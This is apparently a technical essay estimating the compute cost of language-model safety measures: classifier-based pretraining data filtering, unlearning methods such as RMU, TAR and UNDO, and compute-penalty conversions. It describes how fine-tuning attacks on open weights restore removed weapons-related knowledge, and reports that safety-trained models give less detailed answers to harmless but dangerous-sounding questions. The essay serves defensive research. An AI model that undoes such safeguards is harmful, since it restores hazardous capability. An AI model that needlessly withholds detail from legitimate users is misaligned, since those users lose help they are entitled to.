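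The training figure of 15,632 hours also leaves out time lost to crashes and restarts, because O'Brien and colleagues calculated it from the average speed of their GPUs. Including that time would lower the 18% a little.

### Filtering individual tokens

Rathi and Radford ran a classifier over every token in the training data, so s = 1. They also pretrained the classifier themselves, which used additional compute that O'Brien and colleagues avoided by starting from a public model.

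A token such as "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security, depending on the words on both sides of it. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small language models, one that processes text from left to right and one that processes it from right to left. They combined both models' activations for each token and fitted a linear classifier to the result.

The labels came from Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features people can describe in words, identified which tokens activated features related to medicine. Rathi and Radford judged that doing this for the whole training collection would take too much compute. By the formula, scanning everything with Gemma would take 9 ÷ (3 × 1.8), or about 1.7, times the compute used to train their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters. Labelling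 the 10.7 million tokens they used to train and test the classifier takes less than 0.1% of the training compute.

The paper describes the compute used to run the finished classifier as "a small fraction of pretraining compute". This can be estimated from the model sizes it gives, although one of them is ambiguous. It calls the final classifier a 224-million-parameter model, but it counts an earlier pair of 61-million-parameter models as 122 million together. So 224 million is probably the size of each half, which would give the classifier 448 million parameters in total.

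Each half was trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, four times the usual 20. The 1.8-billion-parameter model itself would have trained on about 36 billion tokens, using 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

| Job | If each half has 224 million parameters | If both halves together have 224 million |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the classifier | 12% | 3% |
| Scanning every token | 8% | 4% |
| Total | 20% | 7% |

These percentages are high mainly because the model is small. For a model like O'Brien and colleagues', with 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, the larger version of the classifier would add about 2.4%, compared with 1.2% for the keyword-and-classifier filter, calculated the same way. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the larger classifier would add about 0.2%.

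This filter uses more compute because it scans every document, not because it works on tokens. Rathi and Radford also built a document filter on the same pair of language models, and it would take the same compute to run. Using a keyword search to skip documents would not have saved much with a subject as broad as medicine. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, so even a perfect search could have skipped no more than that. With a narrower subject, such as the methods for making one class of weapon, a search could skip far more.

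A smaller classifier saves more compute. Rathi and Radford compared classifiers by F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On web text, ModernBERT-Large scored 0.812, the pair of 61-million-parameter models 0.880, and the final classifier 0.894. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the smaller pair would have added about 3% to training compute instead of 20%. The final classifier therefore used much more compute for a small gain in F1, but the gain was still useful because Rathi and Radford found that classifiers with better scores also made better filters.

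A developer can also save compute by filtering only part of the training data. If filtering starts 40% of the way through training, the classifier has 40% less text to scan. But Rathi and Radford found that this delay made filtering about ten times less effective, which is too large a loss to justify saving a few percent of training compute.

### How large a classifier to use

The formula for running overhead also gives a limit on classifier size. If the classifier must scan every token and the developer wants it to use no more than 1% of training compute, the classifier can have at most 3% as many parameters as the model. That is about 200 million parameters for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2 billion for a 70-billion-parameter model. A classifier as large as the model would add 33% to training compute.

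Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this limit when it tested filters for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods. At the high-compute end, Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general-purpose model, written rules and asked it to flag documents that broke them. Anthropic also fine-tuned a classifier "much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku", itself the smaller and cheaper model in the Claude range. A simple classifier based on word pairs used orders of magnitude less compute again, and matching a list of names used the least.

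Sonnet had the best F1 score, 0.96, but needed too much compute to scan the whole collection, so Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned classifier, which scored 0.94. They do not publish its size or its FLOPs, so nobody outside the company can calculate the overhead.

Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter that combined the small classifier with Sonnet. This resembles O'Brien and colleagues' design, in which a first step that uses little compute limits how much text reaches a second step that uses more. But models trained on the filtered data were slightly better at answering questions about weapons than models trained without a filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that their F1 scores were misleading because they were measured on synthetic documents that differed from real training data. A larger classifier is therefore not worth its compute until the developer has tested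 it on the kind of text it will sort.

Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing gives 25%), and the model's other abilities showed no significant loss. To keep the two training sets the same size, Chen and colleagues drew the filtered one from a larger pool of text. The classifier therefore scans more tokens than the model trains on, so s is slightly above 1. For example, if a filter removes 5% of the text, s is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05.

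Labelling a training set can use more compute than training a model on it when the classifier is large and the model takes little compute to train. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, used a 7-billion-parameter classifier to label 7.94 million training images as safe or unsafe, which took about 370 GPU-hours. Training the study's 21 generators took about 2,581 GPU-hours, an average of 123 each. Labelling the images therefore took about three times as many GPU-hours as training one generator, and added about 14% to the total for training all 21.

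## Counting the compute that unlearning uses

Light unlearning, a short fine-tuning run on a finished model, takes less than 0.001% of the model's training compute. Unlearning that is harder to undo with fine-tuning takes far more, in some cases about as much as training a new model.

### Three light methods

In gradient difference, each update uses one batch of text from the forget set and one from the retain set. The program runs the model on both, measures the two losses and combines them:

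loss to minimise = −(loss on forget set) + (loss on retain set)

Minimising this objective raises the loss on the forget set and keeps the loss on the retain set low. The loss on the forget set has no upper limit. When Lee and colleagues used gradient difference to remove Korean from their 100-million-parameter model, the loss on Korean text rose from 3.5 to about 35, so the model gave the correct next token almost no probability. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 5.08.

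Entropy maximisation trains a model to be uncertain about the forget set rather than confidently wrong. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and is highest when every token is equally likely. The method replaces the first term of the formula with the distance between the model's outputs on the forget set and an even spread. An even spread over a vocabulary of V tokens gives a loss of ln V, or about 12.45 for the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary that Lee's team used. Their model's loss reached 12.38 on Korean but rose only to 4.99 on English.

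RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the activations inside the model and leaves the outputs to follow. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the WMDP test. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the program picks a random direction u and keeps it for the whole run.
2. On forget text, it compares the model's activations at one layer with c × u, where c is a fixed number that makes the target large.
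3. On retain text, it compares the activations at the same layer with those of a frozen copy of the original model.
4. It updates the parameters to reduce both differences.

In symbols, for each token t,

forget loss = average of ‖updated(t) − c × u‖²

retain loss = average of ‖updated(t) − frozen(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + w × retain loss

where w sets how much the retain set counts. Later layers cannot make sense of the large, meaningless activations, so the model fails on the unwanted subject. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU did less well at removing Korean. At every learning rate that Lee and colleagues tried, it raised the loss on English to 5.46 or more.

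### The cost of light unlearning

All three methods run the model forward and backward on every token, which takes 6 FLOPs per parameter. The frozen copy in RMU only runs forward, and only on retain text, so it adds 2. Entropy maximisation needs the same addition if the developer uses a frozen copy to hold the model's outputs on the retain set steady. With a frozen copy,

unlearning compute = parameters × (6 × forget tokens + 8 × retain tokens)

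For RMU, the formula gives an upper limit. Li and colleagues found that it was enough to measure the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it. They chose layer 7 of the 32 in Zephyr-7B. A program that stopped each forward pass there, and ran the backward pass through only three layers, would use about a seventh of the compute in the formula. The frozen copy also takes up GPU memory, which a FLOP count does not measure.

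Published runs use similar amounts of text. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) and *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) report RMU runs, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tests variants of RMU. The table gives the most forget text each run could have used, assuming every example reached the length limit.

| Run | Examples | Tokens per example | Forget tokens, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, RMU | 800 | 512 | 0.41 million |
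| Lee and colleagues, removing Korean without RMU | 400 | 2,048 | 0.82 million |
| Lee and colleagues, removing weapons knowledge | 3,600 | 256 | 0.92 million |
| *Beyond Forgetting*, variants of RMU | 2,000 | 500 | 1.00 million |
| *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, RMU | 2,000 | 512 | 1.02 million |

Suppose a developer uses the largest of these forget sets, with a retain set of equal size, on a model like the one O'Brien and colleagues trained, with 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens. Unlearning takes (6.86 × 10⁹) × (6 + 8) × (1.024 × 10⁶) = 9.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. That is about 0.0004% of the 2.26 × 10²² FLOPs for the training run, or five minutes on one A100 at full speed. Using 10 million tokens in total would raise the share to 0.002%, and a hundred trial runs with the original two sets would use 0.04%. The earlier worked example, which allowed 0.1 units for light unlearning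 against 100 for training, therefore allowed more compute than unlearning would need here.

RMU uses little compute, but it offers little protection once a model's weights are public. Li and colleagues designed it for models whose weights stay private, and they found that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the lost knowledge.

### Training against a simulated attacker

To make unlearning harder to undo, a developer can simulate the attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance). They first applied a light method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each update after that had four steps:

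1. Fine-tune the model on forget text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along the attack, for example every fourth step, measure the attacked model's entropy on other forget text, and calculate the parameter change that would raise it.
3. Calculate the change that would preserve the original model's abilities on retain text, using a frozen copy for comparison.
4. Undo the simulated attack and apply the combined changes to the model as it was before.

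With a measurement every fourth step, one update takes 64 + 16 + 1 = 81 forward passes and the same number of backward passes, plus a forward pass through the frozen copy. An ordinary fine-tuning update takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

TAR defends against attacks of every length up to 64 steps. Simulating each one separately would take 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 attacker steps per update, so Tamirisa and colleagues instead treated the intermediate points of a single 64-step attack as the shorter attacks. They also varied the length of the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps and found that training against longer attacks gave longer-lasting protection. The compute rises almost in proportion to that length.

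Tamirisa's team ran TAR for 750 updates, with 64 passages in each of the attacker's batches. If every batch held 64 passages of 256 tokens, the run processed about 1 billion tokens. On the 6.86-billion-parameter model, that would take 0.18% of the training compute, roughly 400 times as much as light unlearning but less than O'Brien and colleagues' filter. TAR also needs a lot of GPU memory, so the team moved part of the training program's stored data to ordinary memory during each simulated attack, which takes time but no FLOPs.

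Other methods simulate an attacker who alters the model's internal activations instead of its parameters. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compares the number of passes per update for several methods that train models to keep refusing harmful requests. These methods do not remove knowledge, but their compute can be counted the same way. The table adds TAR and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Lee and colleagues tested as a way to make unlearning more robust. SAM calculates each update at slightly altered parameters, chosen to increase the loss.

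| Method | Forward and backward passes per update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 |
| SAM | 2 |
| Coalson and Hong's method | About 2 |
| Latent or continuous adversarial training | 11 |
| TAR | 81 |

The 11 passes in adversarial training are probably ten to find the most damaging change to the activations and one to update the model. If so, counting passes overstates the compute. The first ten passes don't need the part of the backward pass that works out parameter changes, so each takes 4 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6. The whole update then takes 10 × 4 + 6 = 46 FLOPs per parameter per token, which is 7.7 times an ordinary update instead of 11. This reduction does not apply to TAR because its attacker changes the parameters.

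The number of passes per update also doesn't account for how many updates a method needs. Coalson and Hong's method appears to use little compute in the table, but they repeated the training up to ten times on each model.

### How UNDO works

UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), the method of Lee and colleagues, takes the most compute because it deliberately damages the model and then retrains it:

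1. Unlearn. Apply a light method to the trained model. The result is the teacher.
2. Noise. Make a damaged copy of the teacher, which is the student.
3. Distil. Train the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs on unlabelled pretraining text.

The formula for the damage is

student's starting parameters = (1 − α) × teacher's parameters + α × β × random noise

The factor α runs from 0 to 1, and the higher it is, the less of the teacher the student keeps. At α = 0 the student is an exact copy, and at α = 1 and β = 1 it is a new model with random parameters. β sets the size of the noise and matters much less. Even β = 0, which only shrinks the parameters, can be effective. Noise damages all the model's knowledge, including whatever the light method had hidden, and distillation then restores only the abilities that show in the teacher's outputs.

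Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on two tasks, using entropy maximisation for the unlearning step.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Ability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Ability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Original training run | 2 billion tokens | About 100 million tokens |
| Filtered retraining | 1 billion tokens | About 100 million tokens |
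| Passages per step in training | 400 | 360 |
| Passages per step in distillation | 240 | 360 |

They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. They stopped distillation when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained ability, or after one epoch (a single pass through the pretraining data), whichever came first. They then fine-tuned each student on the removed ability for up to 500 steps. On their scale, 0% means the student relearned as easily as a model with only light unlearning, and 100% means it resisted as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data.

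Adding more noise increased resistance but required more distillation. In the language task, the relationship was roughly linear. Lee's team report that, at the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of filtered retraining with 60–80% of the compute. Because of the one-epoch limit, some students may have stopped before reaching 95%, which would make the ratio too low for that level of quality.

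### Checking the 60–80% figure

This figure is a ratio of training steps, not FLOPs. A distillation step takes more compute than a training step on the same text because the teacher has to process the text too. The student takes 6 FLOPs per parameter per token and a teacher of the same size takes 2, for a total of 8 instead of 6. Storing the teacher's outputs would reduce compute only if several students learned from them, because distillation in a single run covers each passage at most once.

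In the arithmetic task, training and distillation steps used the same number of passages of the same length, so 60–80% of retraining's steps, multiplied by 8 ÷ 6, comes to 80–107% of its FLOPs. At the upper end, UNDO uses slightly more compute than retraining.

The language task is harder to correct because distillation used 240 passages per step and pretraining used 400. Each distillation step therefore covered 60% as many tokens. Including the teacher's forward pass, a distillation step took 0.6 × 8 ÷ 6 = 80% of the compute of a pretraining step, so 60–80% of the steps amounts to 48–64% of the FLOPs.

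However, Lee and colleagues write elsewhere that the language model needed about 35% of its pretraining corpus at α = 0.6. If they mean 35% of the original 2 billion tokens, distillation used 0.7 billion, compared with 1 billion for filtered retraining. Distillation would then have used 93% as many FLOPs as filtered retraining (0.7 × 8 ÷ 6), and α = 0.6 was not the strongest setting. It is unclear from the paper's figures which calculation is right.

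All these ratios leave out the original training run. The conversion given earlier includes it by multiplying the ratio by the size of the retraining run relative to the original run, then adding 1. This relative size is 1 in arithmetic and 0.5 in language, where filtered retraining used half as many tokens as the original run. The paper gives a single range for both tasks, and the table converts both ends of that range for each task.

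| Way of counting | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps, as published | 60% | 80% |
| FLOPs, arithmetic | 80% | 107% |
| FLOPs, language, from passages per step | 48% | 64% |
| FLOPs including the original run, arithmetic | 180% | 207% |
| FLOPs including the original run, language | 124% | 132% |

The last two rows use the original run as the baseline, and the rows above them use filtered retraining. The totals for language look low mainly because half the training data was Korean, which made filtered retraining unusually small compared with the original run. A developer removing a narrow subject would retrain on nearly the full amount of text, as in the arithmetic case.

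The language task may also overstate how much distillation UNDO needs. Half of the distillation text was Korean, which probably did little to repair the student's English. If the developer were removing a narrow subject instead, almost all the text would help repair the abilities the developer wants to keep.

In the earlier worked example, unlearning and distillation took 70 units of compute, and retraining took 100. If 70% is a ratio of steps with equal batches, unlearning and distillation actually took 93 units. A developer who already has an unfiltered model would then save only about 8 units by using UNDO instead of filtering the data and retraining, which takes 101. A developer who has not yet trained a model would use 193 units in total with UNDO and 101 with filtering.

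### The result on a larger model

The 60–80% figure comes only from models with 100 million and 300 million parameters. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion tokens used to pretrain the model. Including the teacher's forward pass, distillation used about 0.02% of the original training compute. A run took around seven hours on a single H200, the successor to the H100.

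UNDO again made the knowledge harder to restore, but accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 4.88 percentage points. UNDO balanced resistance and retained ability about as well as other robust methods, whereas it had clearly outperformed them in the two small tests.

Lee's team could use only light noise, with α = 0.25, because so little distillation could not repair more damage:

| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
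|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

An accuracy of 25% is no better than guessing. In the small tests, by contrast, student models recovered from α = 0.6 after distillation on about 20% of the pretraining corpus in arithmetic and 35% in language. The same shares of Gemma-2-2B's corpus would be 400–700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the Gemma test used, and distilling on them would take 27–47% of the original training compute.

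They suggest that too little distillation caused the weaker result, and that a company with the original data and more compute would do better. That is plausible, but their experiment could not test it. They also lacked Google's pretraining data and instead used a mixture of web text, Wikipedia and example conversations, which may have covered the model's abilities less well.

### Is it better to filter and then distil?

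A commenter on the post announcing UNDO questioned whether it had any advantage over filtering. He argued that a model after RMU behaves roughly like the original model with a built-in filter, producing noise when a text looks harmful and normal predictions otherwise. Distilling that model should therefore have much the same effect as training a classifier on a few labelled examples, removing the text it flags as harmful, and distilling the original model on the rest.

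UNDO saves little compute by using one model as both filter and teacher instead of adding a separate classifier, though the reader thought this might be its main advantage. A classifier with 3% as many parameters as the model adds about 1% to the compute of training, and less to that of distillation, so the two plans differ little in compute.

The authors answered that filtering the text is not enough when the student learns from a teacher that still has the knowledge. Suppose a company has data centres in two places and wants a model to forget one of them. A filter removes every sentence about that location but keeps a harmless sentence about the other. When the teacher predicts the location in the harmless sentence, it gives high probability to both places, and the student learns both. In a preliminary experiment with simple stories, the student did well on the forget data even though the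 authors had filtered it out. When they removed a language instead, filtering and distilling worked, probably because the two kinds of text had little in common.

The reader suspected, with only about 60% confidence, that a model would leak the same facts on harmless text after RMU, but nobody in the discussion had tested this. A developer can avoid the problem by filtering the data before training the teacher, or by training the final model on filtered text without a teacher.

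The paper also points out that unlearning needs far fewer labels than filtering, and that a developer can check the unlearned teacher before spending compute on distillation. With filtering, the developer finds out how well it worked only after training the model.

They also disagreed about whether UNDO used too much compute. The reader estimated that it took about 30% of the compute of retraining to get halfway to the resistance of a filtered model. He had hoped for nearly full resistance at 1% of pretraining compute, and suggested adding noise only to the parts of the model that hold the unwanted knowledge. One author agreed that this was promising. Another conceded that 30% was a lot, but said that developers previously had no way to choose anything between light unlearning and full retraining.

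The reader replied that UNDO, at 50% of the compute of retraining, would use almost as much compute as distilling into a completely new model, while providing less resistance and putting an expensive project at some risk. He later accepted that a version at 10% could be a useful trial before a full distillation run.

The authors' strongest case is the one mentioned earlier, a developer who already plans to distil. If the student is smaller than the teacher, each token takes

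6 × student's parameters + 2 × teacher's parameters

Distilling a 70-billion-parameter teacher into a 7-billion-parameter student takes 140 billion FLOPs per token for the teacher and 42 billion for the student. Over 140 billion tokens, that would total about 2.5 × 10²² FLOPs. Light unlearning of the teacher, with the same forget and retain sets as before, would add 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 0.004%.

This plan protects only the student. The large model still contains the knowledge, so the developer cannot safely publish its weights. The student should also start from random parameters. Some developers instead make a small model by cutting parts out of the large one and repairing it with distillation, but the hidden knowledge could survive in the remaining parameters.

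## Converting lost ability into compute

A safety measure that takes almost no compute to apply can still make the model worse. RMU would use about 0.0004% of the training compute of a 7-billion-parameter model, but it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU by one percentage point. If undefended models gain two points on MMLU each time their training compute doubles, a one-point drop equals half a doubling, so the unlearned model only matches an undefended one trained with 29% less compute. If they gain just half a point per doubling, the same drop is equivalent to training with 75% less compute.

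### The alignment tax

Researchers call what developers give up to make a model safe an alignment tax or safety tax. The *alignment tax* entry in the glossary of LessWrong, an online forum, defines it as the extra developer time, extra compute or lost performance compared with building an unaligned system. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from development expenses and delay.

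The usual measure of lost performance is a drop in benchmark score. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

Part of the drop in ability may come from interference, in which the parameter changes that make a model safer also disturb what it learned in pretraining. Badly calibrated refusals and benchmark sensitivity can add to the drop.

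Lost benchmark points are hard to add to FLOPs because the compute value of a point varies. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimate is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest MATH problems. The curves are S-shaped, so gaining a point takes much more compute near the top than in the steep middle. They stayed stable over time on four of six benchmarks, but the attainable score in mathematics kept rising, so a mathematics conversion based on older models would be wrong for newer ones.

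Benchmarks can also miss part of the loss. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared safety-trained models with copies whose refusal mechanism they had disabled. They gave both versions harmless questions that sounded dangerous and had another model choose the more helpful answer. On two of three question sets, refusals explained little of the difference in helpfulness. The safety-trained models often answered, but with less practical detail. Speakers of other languages generally lost more than English speakers, which an English benchmark would not show.

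*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* proposes measuring lost performance by the extra compute a model needs in use to make up for it. If the model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. This gives a figure in compute, but the total depends on how much people use the model. Running a model takes a third as much compute per token as training it, so

extra compute in use ÷ training compute = tax × tokens processed in use ÷ (3 × training tokens)

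If the tax is 10% and a model processes three times as many tokens in use as in training, the extra compute equals 10% of its training compute. A developer who publishes the weights cannot know how many tokens other people will process.

### From loss to compute

The compute penalty expresses lost ability as a share of training compute. It starts from the model's loss, which changes more smoothly with compute than most benchmark scores do. The calculation has four steps:

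1. Train several undefended models with different amounts of compute, and measure their loss on a test set.
2. Fit the curve loss = a × C^(−b), where C is training compute and a and b are constants.
3. Measure the defended model's loss on the same test set. Find C', the compute at which the curve has that loss, from C' = (a ÷ loss)^(1/b).
4. Report the compute penalty, 1 − C'/C, or the compute slowdown, C/C'.

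If the undefended model trained with compute C lies on the curve, a cancels out:

C'/C = (defended loss ÷ undefended loss)^(−1/b)

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent b of about 0.05 for how loss falls with compute. If an undefended model has a loss of 3.0000 and the defended model has a loss of 3.0078, the defended model's loss is 0.26% higher, and C'/C is 1.0026^(−20), or 0.95. The compute penalty is then 5%, and the slowdown is 1.05.

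For small changes, the penalty is roughly the rise in loss divided by b. The choice of exponent therefore matters a great deal:

| Rise in loss | Penalty if b = 0.05 | Penalty if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 18% | 9% |
| 5% | 62% | 39% |
| 10% | 85% | 61% |

The loss measurement also has to be precise. With b = 0.05, an error of 0.1% in the loss changes the estimate of a small compute penalty by about two percentage points, so a single training run is weak evidence for a penalty of that size.

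Papers name these quantities differently. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls C'/C the "compute ratio". A value of 0.95 in that paper means a 5% penalty, whereas a compute ratio of 0.95 as defined here would mean that the safety measure saved compute.

### Selective gradient masking

The gradient is the set of calculated changes that would reduce a model's loss on some text. SGTM, the method Shilov and colleagues tested, controls which parameters each gradient can change. It reserves a few parameters in every layer for the unwanted subject and handles text according to its label:

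| Text | Treatment during training | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole model runs forward, but the program sets the gradients of the ordinary parameters to zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled as wanted | The program switches off the reserved parameters | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | Normal training | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The model can work without them because it was trained to do so on the text labelled as wanted.

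No classifier finds all the unwanted text, and with filtering, the model trains normally on every document the classifier misses. In the reserved-parameter method, once those parameters have specialised in the unwanted subject, missed text also tends to change them more than it changes the ordinary parameters. In their experiment on removing Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

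For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (which compare tokens) and 64 of 4,096 hidden units (which process each token separately).

The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To convert losses into compute, they trained undefended models with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters and fitted a separate curve for each group of test articles.

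| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (culture, geography, history) | 5% | −10% | −15% |
| Adjacent subjects (medicine, chemistry, environment) | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |

High penalties are the benefit in the biology row and the cost in the other two.

The paper attributes SGTM's 6% penalty on general knowledge to the masking. The model still processed every biology article, but its ordinary parameters learned nothing from them. Those articles made up 3.7% of the tokens, so they could account for much of the penalty.

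The negative penalties come at least partly from the extra text on other subjects that replaced the removed articles. This may not explain all of the weak filter's gain, which was worth 10% more compute, because removing 3.7% of the text leaves room for only 3.8% more of the rest. The model may also have benefited from not having to store biology, or the difference may be partly noise, since a 10% change in compute changes loss by only about 0.5% if b is 0.05.

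The weak filter kept medical articles but still made the model worse at the adjacent subjects, because it removed biology articles that help a model learn those subjects. With the strict filter, the model was only as good at those subjects as an undefended model trained with a third of the compute. SGTM's result fell between those of the two filters because the model could still learn from medical articles.

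If a developer averages the penalties, weighting general knowledge at 90% and the adjacent subjects at 10%, the strict filter's average penalty is −7%, which looks like an improvement, and SGTM's is 8%. A company building a medical assistant would instead rank SGTM ahead of the strict filter.

The penalty also depends on how the masking works. An earlier version of the technique blocked gradients in a way that disturbed the rest of training. Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained with it finished with about the same loss that the weakly filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through training.

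### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology and everything else. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared their loss on medical papers with that of undefended models. At 1.8 billion parameters, replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for removing whole documents.

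Rathi and Radford increased training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means the model was about as good at medical text as an undefended model with 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to one with about 22 million.

Both slowdowns are benefits, but on the retain set even a twofold slowdown would waste half the training compute. Rathi and Radford found no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions in subjects far from medicine, but token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology.

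Document filtering is less precise than token filtering. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were. The filter removed a lot of useful text and still left medical passages in other documents. In tests on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering damaged biology ability less than document filtering did at the same loss on medical text.

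The slowdown grew with model size because extra compute helped the filtered models less. Suppose undefended models follow loss = a × C^(−b) on medical text and filtered ones follow the same kind of curve with a smaller exponent, f. Solving for C' gives

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − f/b)

If b is 0.05 and f is 0.03, increasing compute tenfold multiplies the slowdown by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. If the exponents are equal, the slowdown stays constant.

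The same formula shows when a developer can make up for lost ability by training longer. With a constant slowdown of 1.05 on retained subjects, about 5% more compute restores the original loss. If the defended model improves more slowly than undefended ones, restoring that loss takes more than 5%.

Roland and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, filtering caused a larger penalty on the removed subjects, while the penalty on retained ones stayed small. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more about specific subjects and so lose more when a subject is removed.

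### How far to trust the conversion

A penalty is most reliable when C' falls within the range of compute used to train the undefended models. Shilov and colleagues' smallest undefended model used about 1.8% of the compute of their largest, so their range covers penalties up to about 98%. The two filters' penalties on biology, 95% and 96%, are within that range, but SGTM's 99% is just outside it. Rathi and Radford's smallest undefended model used about 1/890 of the compute of their largest, so their range covers slowdowns up to about 890-fold. The 30-fold slowdown is well within that range, but the 7,000-fold one is about eight times that limit.

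Outside the range, the result depends on the shape of the curve. A simple power law approaches zero as compute grows, but real text is never fully predictable. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) gives a common formula that allows for this:

loss = floor + a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. If N and D grow together, this behaves roughly like a floor plus a power of compute.

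The choice of floor matters more for large rises in loss than for small ones. For example, a curve with no floor and an exponent of 0.05 has the same slope at an undefended model's loss of 3.0 as a curve with a floor of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.1. A 0.26% rise in loss is a 5% penalty on either curve, but a rise to 4.67 is a 7,000-fold slowdown on the curve without a floor and only about 1,800-fold on the other. The 7,000-fold result is therefore good evidence that token filtering removed far more medical knowledge than document filtering, but the exact factor is uncertain.

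Extrapolating to larger models is also risky. *Predictable Scale* (2025), which draws on about 1,000 trained models, describes the limits of existing scaling laws for predicting large models from small ones.

Some losses have no equivalent in compute. Gradient difference raised the Korean loss of Lee and colleagues' model tenfold, to far above the loss of an untrained model that gives every token the same probability. The power law would convert that rise into a 10²⁰-fold slowdown, even though the model could relearn Korean quickly. For light unlearning, the conversion is useful only on the retain set.

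The measured penalty also depends on the test set. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that a model's loss on one collection of text predicts its loss on another, but that the relationship depends on the training data. Filtering changes the training data, so a 5% penalty on encyclopedia articles may not be 5% on computer code. The test set must also contain only material the model is meant to retain. If it includes biology that the developer wanted to remove, part of the measured penalty is the intended effect. Rathi and Radford removed medical documents from their non-medical test sets, then removed individual medical tokens from the remaining documents.

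Loss is only a stand-in for ability. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that loss depends on the probability of the correct token and ignores how that token ranks against the others. If that probability falls from 60% to 50% and no other token exceeds 20%, the loss on the token rises from 0.51 to 0.69, but a program that always picks the most likely token will still produce the same text.

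Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models medical questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and the token-filtered model's written answers were correct at most a tenth as often as the undefended model's. These results support the finding of a large slowdown but do not confirm its size.

Shilov and colleagues could not usefully test their models for dangerous abilities because the models were too small. Instead, they checked whether a few badly predicted tokens had inflated the average loss on biology, and found that the loss had risen across many tokens. They also adjusted the output probabilities before measuring loss, because deleting parameters can make some tokens almost impossible for the model to produce.

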